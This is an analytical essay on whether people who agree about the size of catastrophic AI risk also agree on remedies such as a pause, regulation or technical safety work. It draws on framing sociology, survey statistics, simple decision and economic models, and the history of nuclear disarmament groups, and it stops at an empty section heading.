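# Whether agreement on the diagnosis of AI risk predicts agreement on remedies

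## What counts as a diagnosis, a remedy and a prediction

Many people inside and outside the AI industry think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe: human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. They disagree about what to do. Some want governments to halt or slow the development of the most capable systems. Others want development to continue under binding rules, or put most of their hope in research to make the systems themselves safe. Sociologists who study social movements distinguish between a *diagnosis* and a *remedy*. A diagnosis is a view of what the problem is, how likely and how bad it is, what causes it and who is responsible. A remedy is a view of what should be done, by whom, with what instrument and when. People can share a diagnosis without sharing a remedy, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

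Two imaginary people, Ana and Ben, both put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 10%. Ana wants a pause, while Ben wants the companies to keep building and safety research to go much faster. They may differ about where the danger comes from or what governments can enforce, or they may agree on all of that and weigh the harms and benefits differently. Whether a pollster would group them together depends on whether the poll asks only for the probability or only about the pause.

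### Framing tasks and the functions of a frame

In sociology, *framing* means the work activists do to give a situation a meaning that other people will share and act on. David Snow and Robert Benford divided this work into three tasks in 1988, and reviewed the research that followed in *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000). Diagnostic framing presents a situation as a problem with a cause and someone to hold responsible. Prognostic framing presents a solution and a strategy for reaching it. Motivational framing gives people a reason to join in. In *What strikes the responsive chord*, Ketelaars (2016) treats diagnosis as the questions of what the problem is and who or what is to blame, and prognosis as the question of what should be done. In this vocabulary, the forecast that AI will kill people is part of the diagnosis, and the proposal for preventing it is the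 prognosis. This differs from medicine, where a prognosis is a forecast.

Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, made a similar division for texts, especially news reports, in *Framing* (1993). He argued that frames define problems, diagnose causes, make moral judgments and suggest remedies. His example was the Cold War frame in American foreign news, which identified civil wars as problems, blamed them on communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side. The two schemes sort sentences about AI as follows.

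| Sentence | Framing task | Function of a frame |
|---|---|---|
| "Future AI systems could escape human control and kill most people." | Diagnostic | Defines the problem |
| "The danger comes from companies racing to build what they cannot control." | Diagnostic | Diagnoses the cause |
| "It is wrong for a few firms to gamble with everyone's lives." | Diagnostic | Makes a moral judgment |
| "Governments should halt the training of larger models, which would give safety research time to catch up." | Prognostic | Suggests a remedy |
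| "Write to your representative this week; the vote is close." | Motivational | No counterpart |

Entman treats the cause and the moral verdict as separate functions, while Snow and Benford combine them in a single diagnostic task. He has no equivalent of their call to action. His remedy function includes predicting what the treatment will do. That prediction matters for Ana and Ben, who could agree on everything in the first three rows of the table and still disagree about whether a halt would give safety research any useful time. Entman also noted that a sentence can perform several of the functions or none, and that a frame need not contain all four, so a text may describe the danger vividly without proposing a remedy.

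*Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (2026), a frame analysis, applies the scheme to writing on AI. Its coders sorted texts into two classes by moral judgment, according to whether they treat generative AI as harmful or as both harmful and beneficial. They needed five classes for the recommended treatment: expand access to the technology, resist it, regulate it, devise strategies to mitigate its harms, or reform it. Knowing a text's moral judgment class is therefore not enough to determine which of the five treatments it recommends, though a finer coding of the diagnosis might do better.

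Benford and Snow report some case studies in which a movement organisation's remedies tended to match its diagnosis, because naming a cause limits which solutions look "reasonable". They also report that organisations within one movement differ largely over prognosis, meaning what should be done about the problem. Both findings can be true if a diagnosis rules out some remedies but leaves several open. However, the evidence comes from organisations, which have to present a coherent platform in public, whereas individuals answering a survey do not.

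Oliver and Johnston, in *What a Good Idea! Ideologies and Frames in Social Movement Research*, trace the three tasks to the sociologist John Wilson, who in 1973 split ideology into diagnosis, prognosis and rationale. They argue that treating these as separate tasks hides their unity as one system of ideas. If they are right, people hold a diagnosis and a remedy together, as parts of one ideology. But their own definition of ideology suggests why people who share a diagnosis might disagree on the remedy. It combines a theory of how society works with values and norms for action, and they point out that defenders and opponents of capitalism can hold the same theory of the market economy. Snow and Benford, in *Clarifying the Relationship between Framing and Ideology*, replied that people's values and beliefs are often contradictory, rarely form an integrated whole, and can be tightly or loosely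 coupled. Neither pair measured how tight the coupling is, but for AI risk a survey can do so by asking the same people about both the danger and the response.

### Layers of a diagnosis, layers of a remedy

"They agree on the diagnosis" can mean that they agree there is a problem, or that they agree on how likely the bad outcome is, what mechanism would cause it, or who is to blame.

Likelihood is the layer of a diagnosis that surveys of AI opinion can most easily quantify. A *risk estimate*, the probability a person gives to a catastrophe, means little without a specified outcome and date. A 10% chance of extinction by 2100 is a different worry from a 10% chance of losing human control by 2035. The estimate's meaning also depends on whether the person assumes that nothing is done about the danger or factors in what she expects to happen, including any laws she thinks governments will pass.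 Someone who is confident that governments will impose a pause may give a low estimate and still strongly support the pause.

People who give the same probability can also have different mechanisms in mind. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that combines earlier classifications of AI risk, sorts causes by which entity's actions led to the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and when in a system's development the risk arises. Ana might get her 10% from the risk that an AI system pursues goals nobody gave it, and Ben from the risk that a terrorist uses a model to design a pathogen. Even if they agreed on the mechanism, they could disagree about whether to blame the companies, the governments that failed to restrain them, or a rival state whose progress makes everyone hurry. Benford and Snow stress that people who agree on the nature of a problem do not automatically agree on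 its source, which Benford's 1993 study of frame disputes among peace activists had documented.

A remedy consists of a goal, an instrument, an actor and a timing. Two people may both want to prevent anyone from building a system its builder cannot control, but one may favour prohibition and the other licensing. Among those who favour licensing, some would want a national agency to issue the licences and others an international body. People who agree on the instrument and the actor may still disagree about whether to begin now or only after a model shows a specified dangerous ability. A poll question about whether "the government should do more about AI" mentions only the actor, so a large majority could say yes and still disagree deeply about what law the government should pass.

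Three broad remedies recur in the debate. A *pause* stops the development of the most capable AI systems or forces it to slow. *Regulation* allows development to continue under binding rules, such as audits, licences, reporting duties and liability for harm. A *technical fix* is research and engineering to make AI systems themselves safe, such as better ways of training a model to do what its developers intend.

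These remedies are compatible, and people often want more than one. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a paper on competing visions of AI, describes those who warn of existential risk as a camp that pushes for both technical alignment research and global containment strategies. By that description, Ana and Ben are in the same camp. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which later editions have superseded, left political and legal measures outside its scope but called them equally important and "highly intertwined" with technical ones. It also concluded that existing technical methods reduce risk but cannot prove a system safe, which gives supporters of technical work a reason to want other measures too.

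The categories of remedy also overlap. A campaigner may want a pause to give researchers time for a technical fix. A licensing law that bars a model from going further if it fails a safety test is regulation, but it is also a pause for the developer whose model fails. Two respondents thinking of that same law could therefore choose different answers.

### Three senses of "predicts"

Suppose a pollster asks 100 people whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is high or low and whether they support a pause, and gets these answers.

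| | Back a pause | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the risk high | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Rate the risk low | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

Support for a pause runs at 60% among those who rate the risk high and 20% among those who rate it low. One common summary of such a link is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the two answers have no linear relation. For two yes-or-no answers it is

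(36 × 32 − 24 × 8) / √(60 × 40 × 44 × 56) = 960 / 2,432 ≈ 0.39.

The numerator compares people whose answers go together (high and yes, or low and no) with people whose answers don't. The denominator adjusts for how many people gave each answer. A value of 0.39 is a fairly strong link between two single survey questions.

Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance explained, here about 16%. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p), where p is the share who answer yes. For all 100 people, that is 0.44 × 0.56, or about 0.246. It is 0.24 in the high-risk group and 0.16 in the low-risk group, which averages to 0.208 when weighted by group size. Knowing the diagnosis therefore reduces the variance in support for a pause by about 16%. The other 84% comes from values, trust in government, views about China, or noise in the answers.

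The everyday meaning of "agreement" is closest to the chance that two people who share a diagnosis also share a remedy. If we draw two people at random from a group, with replacement, the chance that both back the pause or both do not is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of the group that backs it. That chance is 51% for the whole group (0.44² + 0.56²), 52% for two high-risk people and 68% for two low-risk people.

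Knowing that two people both rate the risk high raises the chance that they agree about a pause by roughly one percentage point, in a population where the correlation between risk ratings and support for a pause is 0.39. The increase is small because agreement depends only on how far a group is from an even split. If p is the share of a group that supports a pause, the chance that two members agree is ½ + 2(p − ½)². Support is 44% in the whole population and 60% in the high-risk group, which are 6 and 10 points from an even split. Support in the low-risk group is 20%, or 30 points from an even split, so its members agree with one another far more often, mostly in not wanting a pause. For two high-risk people to agree 90% of the time, about 95% of the group would have to back a pause, or about 95% refuse it.

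In this example, sharing a diagnosis somewhat predicts agreement about the pause. Pairs of people with the same diagnosis, whether both see high risk or both see low risk, agree about the pause 57% of the time, compared with 44% for pairs with different diagnoses. Most of the gap comes from how often people who see low risk agree with each other.

A campaigner who wants to know whether worried people are more likely to support her should compare the 60% and the 20%. Someone building a coalition of people who are already worried needs the 52%, which a strong correlation cannot replace. Neither measure establishes a cause. Fear of catastrophe may lead people to want a pause, but people may also play down a danger because they dislike the remedy others propose for it.

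### Range restriction

The people whose views on AI risk are easiest to collect have often selected themselves. For example, few signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction risk are likely to think the danger is trivial. Samples like this produce *range restriction*, the weakening of a correlation when nearly everyone in the sample has the same value on one of the two measures.

In the 100-person example, changing only the mix of high and low risk ratings can weaken the correlation. If 95 people rate the risk high and 5 rate it low, and each group backs a pause at the same rate as before (57 of the 95 and 1 of the 5), the correlation drops from 0.39 to 0.18. People who rate the risk high are still three times as likely to back the pause, but too few people rate it low for that difference to affect the correlation much. If nobody rated it low, the correlation would be undefined, because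 its formula would divide zero by zero.

*Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, shows how large the effect can be in real data, using the scores of people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. The correlation between the two scores is 0.66 in the full sample, 0.43 among people who scored above 1200 on the SAT, and 0.25 among those who scored above a cut-off on each test. The last group resembles a sample of activists, because a movement recruits activists partly for their diagnosis and partly for their remedy.

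A standard correction exists, and RDocumentation's *rangeCorrection*, the manual page for a statistical function, states it:

R = r(S/s) / √(1 − r² + r²(S/s)²).

Here r is the correlation in the restricted sample, R is the estimate for the full population, and s and S are the standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) of the selected variable in the restricted sample and the full population. The high scorers' SAT scores have about half the spread of the full sample's. Putting that ratio and r = 0.43 into the formula gives 0.68, close to the true 0.66.

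The correction for range restriction can't be counted on to be that accurate with AI risk. It assumes a straight-line relation with even scatter around it, and it requires knowing the spread in the full population. *Have Standard Formulas Correcting Correlations for Range Restriction been Adequately Tested?* checked such formulas against an unusual data set that allowed comparison with real values, and reported that even minor irregularities in the distributions distort the results. Risk estimates that bunch near zero, with a long tail of high numbers, would be a much larger irregularity. An unselected sample is safer. For tests of military recruits, the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) advised that the correlation should ideally come from a random sample of all applicants, although researchers usually have data only on those who got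 in and stayed.

Selection can also exaggerate a correlation. *Direct Selection* shows that this happens when a study keeps the two ends of a distribution and drops the middle. A study that compared members of a pause campaign with declared accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, would select people this way, and its correlation would be weak evidence about the many people who belong to neither group.

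Unlike the correlation, the pair figure doesn't depend on the mix of risk estimates in the sample. In the example, two people who rate the risk as high agree on a remedy 52% of the time, whether the sample includes forty people who rate it as low or none. So in a survey of specialists who nearly all take the danger seriously, the split over remedies is more informative than a weak correlation between risk and remedy. But the pair figure is still distorted when people are selected for their views on the remedy. Members of a pause campaign, for example, agree about a pause because they joined to support one.

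### Rating and choosing

Pollsters can ask people to judge each remedy separately or to choose between remedies. Suppose that 90% of worried people approve of a pause, 90% approve of regulation and 90% approve of more safety research. Two of them picked at random would agree about any one of these remedies 82% of the time. If the same people were asked which remedy they want most and split evenly, two of them would give the same answer 33% of the time. A newspaper could therefore report the same opinions as consensus or division, depending on which question the pollster asked.

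Correlations between survey answers can depend on whether people rate items or rank them. *The Measurement of Values for Children* describes an experiment in the 1980 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults, which randomly assigned people to rate 13 qualities in children one by one or rank them by importance. Earlier studies it reviews had found that the two methods put qualities in much the same order for a group as a whole but matched less well for individuals, mainly because people who rate can give several items the same mark. According to the paper, if some respondents mark most things high and others do not, the items will correlate positively whatever their content. In a survey about AI, people with this habit could report a high risk and strong support for every remedy, which would link diagnosis to remedy even if no one had reasoned from one to the other. Ranking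 has its own constraint, since one remedy can move up only if another moves down.

Ranking takes about three times as long as rating, according to one estimate in that review, and one study the review cites found that ratings predicted other measures somewhat better. But ratings are weakest when respondents like everything on the list. For that case, *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) proposes comparing two items at a time, though it acknowledges that people who give every item the same rating may be answering sincerely.

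Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, tested the difference against behaviour. They asked a representative sample of US citizens about ten policies, randomly assigning each person to one of three formats. One group reported how strongly they favoured or opposed each policy. Another did the same and also rated how important each issue was to them. The last group received 100 credits to buy votes for or against the policies. The price of votes on a policy was the square of their number, so two votes cost 4 credits and ten cost all 100. Respondents then had chances to act on an issue, for instance by donating to a gun control group or writing to a senator about the minimum wage.

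The plain ratings did reasonably well at identifying people who would act on their opinions. Adding the importance question helped somewhat, and the credit budget gave the most consistent improvement, in part because it separated people who would all have ticked "strongly favour". The format also changed a substantive conclusion. Ratings of a policy barely distinguished the people who stood to benefit from it, but the votes people bought did. The format could likewise affect whether a survey finds a link between diagnosis and remedy. Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that the budget demands more thought, that some people may fall back on shortcuts, and that a tight budget can force arbitrary cuts.

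The remedies people choose also depend on which ones they are offered. Entman recalls that before the Gulf War, American news coverage defined the problem in one way and offered two remedies, war now or sanctions now with war probably later, but rarely presented negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait as an option. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports by US state committees, found that the committees treated AI as unavoidable and its dangers as something regulation could handle, and similarly left out most discussion of slowing or refusing adoption. Survey respondents who want a pause can't say so if the only options are licences, audits and liability.

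## Why one diagnosis can support several remedies

Suppose two people agree on the chance of a catastrophe if nobody acts to prevent it. To choose a remedy, each still has to judge how much risk would remain with the remedy in place, how likely anyone is to carry it out, what it would cost, and how bad the catastrophe would be compared with that cost. Decision theory combines these judgements into an expected value:

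value = s × (p0 − p) × 100 − c.

Here p0 is the risk without the remedy, p is the risk with it, and s is the chance that governments or companies carry it out. The 100 is the loss if the catastrophe happens. In the same units, c is what society loses by attempting the remedy, even if the attempt fails.

Suppose person A puts p0 at 20%. She thinks a pause has a 50% chance of happening, would cut the risk to 5% and would cost 2 units, so its value is 0.5 × 0.15 × 100 − 2 = 5.5. She gives regulation an 80% chance and a cost of 1 unit, but she expects it to leave the risk at 15%, so its value is 3. She gives a technical fix a 90% chance and a cost of 0.5 units, but she expects it to leave the risk at 17%. Its value is therefore 2.2, and she prefers a pause to both alternatives.

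B agrees with A on everything except the politics, and gives the pause a 10% chance of happening. C shares B's figures, except that C expects technical work to bring the risk down to 10%. D shares B's views on costs and politics but puts the initial risk at 5%, falling to 1% under a pause, 3% under regulation and 4.5% under a technical fix.

| Person | Risk without a remedy | Value of a pause | Value of regulation | Value of a technical fix | Choice |
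|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5.5 | 3 | 2.2 | Pause |
| B | 20% | −0.5 | 3 | 2.2 | Regulation |
| C | 20% | −0.5 | 3 | 8.5 | Technical fix |
| D | 5% | −1.6 | 0.6 | −0.05 | Regulation |

A, B and C would give a pollster the same answer about the size of the danger, but each wants a different remedy. B and D both want regulation, although their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of four and D expects to gain much less from regulation. If asked to rate each remedy separately, A, B and C would all approve of both regulation and technical work.

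Small changes in A's estimates would change her mind. She would switch to regulation if she thought the pause had less than a one-in-three chance of happening, or if she put its downsides at more than 4.5 units.

A's risk estimate mostly determines whether she wants any remedy, and above about 6% it has no effect on which one she prefers. Suppose each remedy removes a fixed share of the risk, which on her figures is three quarters for a pause, a quarter for regulation and 15% for a technical fix. If she put the risk below about 4%, no remedy would be worth its cost. Between about 4% and 6%, she would prefer the technical fix because it is cheap. Above that, she would prefer the pause, whether she put the risk at 7% or 90%.

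The formula simplifies by treating the remedies as rivals, although many people want all of them, and by assuming that a failed attempt leaves the risk unchanged. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, development might move to less scrupulous actors or into the military, or a premature pause might make people unwilling to pause later. If a failed pause raised the risk from 20% to 22%, the value of trying would drop from 5.5 to 4.5 for A and from −0.5 to −2.3 for B. The more someone doubts that a pause will happen, the more the chance of backfiring counts against trying.

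### Would the remedy happen, and would it work?

Real proposals contain the same disagreements. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt set out five plans, each requiring less political will than the one before. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years, and under Plan C, the leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on safety. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company works on safety with limited computing power. Under Plan E, almost nobody tries to reduce the risk. Greenblatt's estimates of the risk that AI takes over range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

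Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, even though Plan A leaves the least risk, because they need far less political will. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites his estimates of the remaining risk, about 45% under Plan D (which it describes as roughly today's world) and about 7% under Plan A, to show how much difference political will could make. The same numbers can therefore support either working within current politics or trying to change it, depending on how far one thinks campaigning can raise the chance of Plan A.

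A person can change their estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt a remedy without changing their view of the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has published a plan for delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to Lawfare, which interviewed him about the plan, he has already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it.

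His group has also shown how one diagnosis can lead to different forms of regulation. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) works through an example in which going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top human experts takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It considers four measures:

- a temporary pause, intended as a stopgap
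- minimum shares of computing power for outside customers and for published safety research
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research
- a cap on the risk each company may run per month, as judged by outside assessors

The group considers the cap the best of these if a competent government runs it, and estimates that such a regime could reduce the risk to about 40% while the US stayed ahead of China. But because risk assessment is subjective, an incompetent or malicious government could do more damage with a cap than with a computing-power rule that treats every company alike. Two readers could accept both the 75% and the 40% and still choose different measures because one of them trusts the government less. Asking them only about the danger of AI would not reveal that difference.

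In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan keeps the 75% fixed and varies the productivity of safety research. In his model, a regulator wants to promise that the monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that development will run at most 12 months late, so that a rival does not catch up. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times more dangerous than the ceiling allows, so research has to halve the danger nearly six times. At Gan's baseline productivity, that takes at least 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to safety. The deadline allows 30 months in total (18 months of development at full speed plus the 12-month delay).

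To keep both promises, safety research must be at least 57% as productive as the baseline (17.2 divided by 30). If it is only half as productive, the work takes more than 34 months, and the regulator has to accept either more danger or a longer delay. If productivity is about a fifth above the minimum, a lab could do its safety research first and then repeat its normal development path. Gan estimates that if the lab also kept putting spare computing power into safety, this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The baseline comes from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan points out that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research. Two people could therefore agree on the 75% chance of catastrophe but disagree about whether a year's delay is long enough to help, and there would be no data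 to settle the disagreement.

### When values decide

People can also agree on every forecast and weigh the outcomes differently. The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), isolated this possibility in a model where AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a fixed chance of human extinction for each year of use. Society chooses how many years to run it. The best policy is to keep going until

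v(c) = g / δ.

On the right, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly extinction risk. On the left, v(c) is the value of a year of life to someone with consumption c, as a multiple of c. Jones puts v(c) at about 6 in the United States today. As people get richer, another year of life becomes more valuable relative to another percentage point of growth, so eventually the gamble stops being worth taking.

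With a yearly risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 10, and the AI should run until v(c) has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Consumption then has to rise 55-fold before v(c) reaches 10, so society should run the AI for 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and society should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

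People with identical views of the danger can arrive at 40 years or 4.5 years because they disagree about γ, which reflects what wealth is worth to them. The risk estimate still matters a great deal in this model. At a yearly risk of 2%, the right-hand side falls to 5, already below 6, so society should not run the AI at all, whatever γ is. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration.

His second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when society adopts the AI, and calculates the highest risk worth taking. If AI delivers 10% growth, the limits are as follows.

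| γ | AI leaves death rates unchanged | AI halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Someone who puts the risk at 20% and has a γ of 2 should refuse the gamble if AI offers only wealth, but accept it if AI also doubles life expectancy. Longer life makes such a difference because it does not lose value the way extra consumption does. Even infinite consumption would raise the highest risk that person should accept only from 4.9% to 7.1%.

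Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the risk a person should accept. With infinite consumption, a γ of 2 and no medical gains, Jones finds that it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more is at stake. If AI also halves death rates, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because many future generations would enjoy the longer lives. So two people who both want to protect future generations can reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about what AI will do for medicine.

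Jones's model in *The AI Dilemma* leaves out the possibility that waiting could make AI safer. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include it, and in August 2025 reported a coding error in the table of optimal pauses. With the corrected code, a pause is optimal for some parameter values.

Bostrom's model accounts for waiting and counts only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would bring medicine that keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence carries a chance x of killing everyone, launching now beats never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when the risk is below 97%. This limit is so high mostly because of the 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life expectancy,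 the limit would be 33%.

The choice looks different when society can wait for safety research, though people keep dying in the meantime. Bostrom gives a formula for the best delay:

t = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)].

Here m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), p0 is the risk of launching today, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. If p0 is the 20% that A, B and C agreed on, the best delay still varies widely with r. If research cuts the risk by 1% a year, the best delay is zero, because waiting achieves too little. The delay is 8 months if the risk falls by 10% a year and a little over three years if it falls by 30%. It shortens again to about 15 months if the risk falls by 90% a year, because research soon removes most of the risk.

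Bostrom then varies his assumptions about what people value. A preference for benefits that come sooner usually lengthens the best delay, since most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. The same preference shortens it if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, because waiting postpones the improvement. The best delay is also longer if people are reluctant to risk the years they already have for a chance at more. It would be significantly longer if a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years, but Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that old age seems unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness.

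He also separates the time before anyone can build such a system from the time between building it and releasing it. Safety research should progress fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is therefore to move quickly at first and then pause for months or a few years before release. Someone who accepts this could support a pause but oppose every proposal to begin one now.

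The most important assumption is whose interests count. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that he set aside the case in which future generations matter, and that an overall verdict would have to include it. In 2003 he had shown that, if they matter, even very long delays can in theory be worthwhile as long as they make extinction less likely. One commenter on the paper at LessWrong, a discussion forum, objected that existing people also want the world not to end, which a count of their own life-years leaves out. The model implies that older people should generally want an earlier launch for their own sake. But in *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, aged 58, read the paper as an argument for acceleration and called that position abhorrent.

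Both models are so simple that their exact cutoffs deserve little trust, and Bostrom says that his does not by itself support any policy. The models do show that people can share a risk estimate, each hold consistent values, and still disagree about whether to stop. Only data on real people could show whether differences in values explain much of the actual disagreement.

### Does a complete diagnosis settle the remedy?

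One objection is that A, B and C agree only on a single number, which is an incomplete diagnosis. If they also agreed on where the danger comes from and how hard it is to remove, they might agree on remedies too. For example, someone convinced that researchers cannot solve alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) in time can hardly rely on a technical fix.

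The objection is right that detail narrows the options. Gan, following earlier work by Bostrom, distinguishes the danger of running a powerful model, which builds up month by month, from the danger of each advance to a stronger one. A pause removes the danger from advances while it lasts, but does not reduce the danger from models already running. If one person attributes her 20% to existing models and another attributes it to the next generation, they have good reason to disagree about a pause even before considering politics or cost.

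An extreme diagnosis can leave only one remedy worth choosing. Bostrom says that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for a global ban on advanced AI, regard doom from superintelligence as almost certain. Suppose someone with a similar view puts the risk at 95% and thinks that regulation or technical work would lower it only to 94%, while a pause would lower it to 20%. Even with B's pessimism about the chance of a pause, the formula gives the pause a value of 5.5, against 0.4 for a technical fix and −0.2 for regulation. The low odds of achieving a pause don't give this person a reason to choose another remedy, because the others would barely reduce the risk.

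A less extreme version leaves more room for different remedies, because ruling out one remedy does not determine which of the others is best. If C came to believe that technical work would achieve nothing, the value of a technical fix would fall from 8.5 to −0.5. C would then switch to regulation rather than the pause, because the pause would still have only a 10% chance of happening.

Even people who agree that the risk is extreme can disagree about the remedy because their values differ. Suppose the risk is 95% and safety research will never reduce it. On Bostrom's assumptions, launching superintelligence gives people now alive an expected 0.05 × 1,400 = 70 more years, against 40 if nobody ever launches it, so launching is better in his simplest model. Never launching is better only if the risk is above 97%. On Jones's figures, a person with a risk aversion (γ) of 2 who expects AI to halve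 death rates should refuse any risk above 29%. Most people would probably find a 95% chance of killing everyone unacceptable whatever the benefit, but that judgement depends on their values, and they couldn't reach it just by learning more about the danger.

It is also doubtful that "researchers cannot solve alignment in time" belongs to the diagnosis, because it is a forecast of how well a remedy will work at the present pace. A claim such as "nobody can reliably check what goals an AI system has" describes the problem, and it is true or false whatever anyone proposes to do. Whether researchers will solve alignment in time depends on how many of them there are, how much computing power they get and how long they have. Someone may want a pause because she thinks they will fail in five years but succeed in thirty. In the formula, her belief corresponds to the risk that remains after a technical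 fix. In Gan's model, it corresponds to the productivity of safety research, which can change while the 75% stays fixed.

If "diagnosis" also included such forecasts, the chance that governments will act, and the downsides if they do, two people who shared a diagnosis would agree on a remedy unless their values differed. That would be unsurprising, because they would already agree on nearly everything that makes remedies controversial.

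In a survey, people's answers about whether researchers will solve alignment in time will probably correlate with their support for a pause, partly because the first question is already about a competing remedy, alignment research. Asking how likely a catastrophe is if nobody does anything more to prevent it would better test how far the diagnosis alone predicts support for a pause.

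## Evidence from earlier movements and policy disputes

Sociologists studied disagreements within social movements long before there was a movement about AI risk. The closest parallel is the campaign against nuclear weapons in the 1980s. Its members feared a catastrophe on a comparable scale, and one of their main demands was a *freeze* on developing the weapons, which resembles a pause in AI development. Robert Benford, one of the two sociologists who devised the framing tasks, studied the disarmament groups in Austin, Texas, and published an analysis of their disputes with one another in 1993.

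### Disputes among disarmament groups

Benford called these arguments *frame disputes* and sorted them into three kinds. In the first two, activists disagree about the diagnosis, such as why the arms race exists, or about the remedy, such as whether a freeze would end it. Benford and Snow describe both as disputes over reality, whether "present or projected"; the diagnosis concerns the present and the remedy concerns the future. The third kind, a *frame resonance dispute*, is about how to present an issue so that as many people as possible join in. Two activists could agree that arms manufacturers drive the arms race and that a freeze would stop it, but still argue about whether to mention the manufacturers in a leaflet.

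Movements can change the remedy they propose in public to make it more appealing. *The Role of Ideas*, a textbook chapter on social movements, gives the example of a ballot measure in California. The organisers first proposed a freeze on developing nuclear weapons and a transfer of money from weapons programmes to "human needs". When polls showed that this version would fail, they limited the measure to nuclear weapons, and it passed. The final text did not show how many of its supporters also wanted to transfer the money.

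Blame often caused the most bitter conflicts in the disarmament movement. Peace groups disagreed about whether the nuclear threat came mainly from a general decline in morality, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated international order, the United States, the Soviet Union, or both countries. In Austin, according to *The Role of Ideas*, some organisations wanted to focus on underlying causes such as the power of the weapons industry, and others on the politicians and policies that fuelled the arms race.

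These views could lead to different programmes, even among activists who could all vote for a freeze. An activist who blames the defence industry has a reason to campaign for converting its factories to civilian work. One who blames the Soviet Union has a reason to insist on inspections before any agreement, and one who blames a decline in morality may expect little from treaties.

The Austin disputes are good evidence that people can be equally alarmed by a danger and disagree about its source. They are weaker evidence that people who share a complete diagnosis choose different remedies, because many of these activists did not share one.

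Ford (2025), in *Struggling with The Bomb*, describes a similar split in the disarmament community, between people who focus on the weapons and people who focus on the security conditions behind them. The first group can count any cut in warheads as progress, while the second may think that cuts will not last unless governments first deal with the conflicts that made them want the weapons.

### Disagreement without a split

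Benford found that the disputes both harmed and helped the Austin movement. *Infighting and Insurrection* (Ghaziani and Kretschmer, 2019), a review of research on conflict inside movements, summarises the effects. The disputes used up some groups' resources and halted their organising, but spurred others into action. They could cause splits but also make a group more cohesive. They also helped activists divide the work of explaining the cause, with different groups developing different accounts of strategy and identity.

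Splits are therefore a poor measure of how much the members of a movement disagree. William Gamson's 1975 study of 53 protest groups associated factional splits with failure, but Ghaziani and Kretschmer point out that he counted only formal schisms, so a group whose members argued about remedies for years but stayed together would have counted as undivided. Other research in their review found that organisations with relaxed entry requirements and no test of political orthodoxy resist splitting, while exclusive organisations tend to produce factions. Two movements whose members disagree equally deeply about remedies could therefore have very different numbers of splits.

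The National Organization for Women, an American feminist group, split twice in its early years over particular remedies. A conservative group from Ohio walked out of a conference because the organisation had decided to support abortion rights, and later formed the Women's Equity Action League. Many members with ties to trade unions left over the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed change to the US Constitution that would have required equality for women in all areas of the law. The amendment would have invalidated the special protections for working women that unions had long championed.

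The union members could accept that women suffered discrimination and still object that this remedy would destroy something they valued. In the previous section's formula, that objection corresponds to a higher c, the cost of attempting a remedy. Loyalty probably mattered too, since the members had to choose between the women's organisation and their unions. We can't tell from this episode how many of them would have supported the amendment if their unions had been neutral.

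### Does a diagnosis narrow the remedies?

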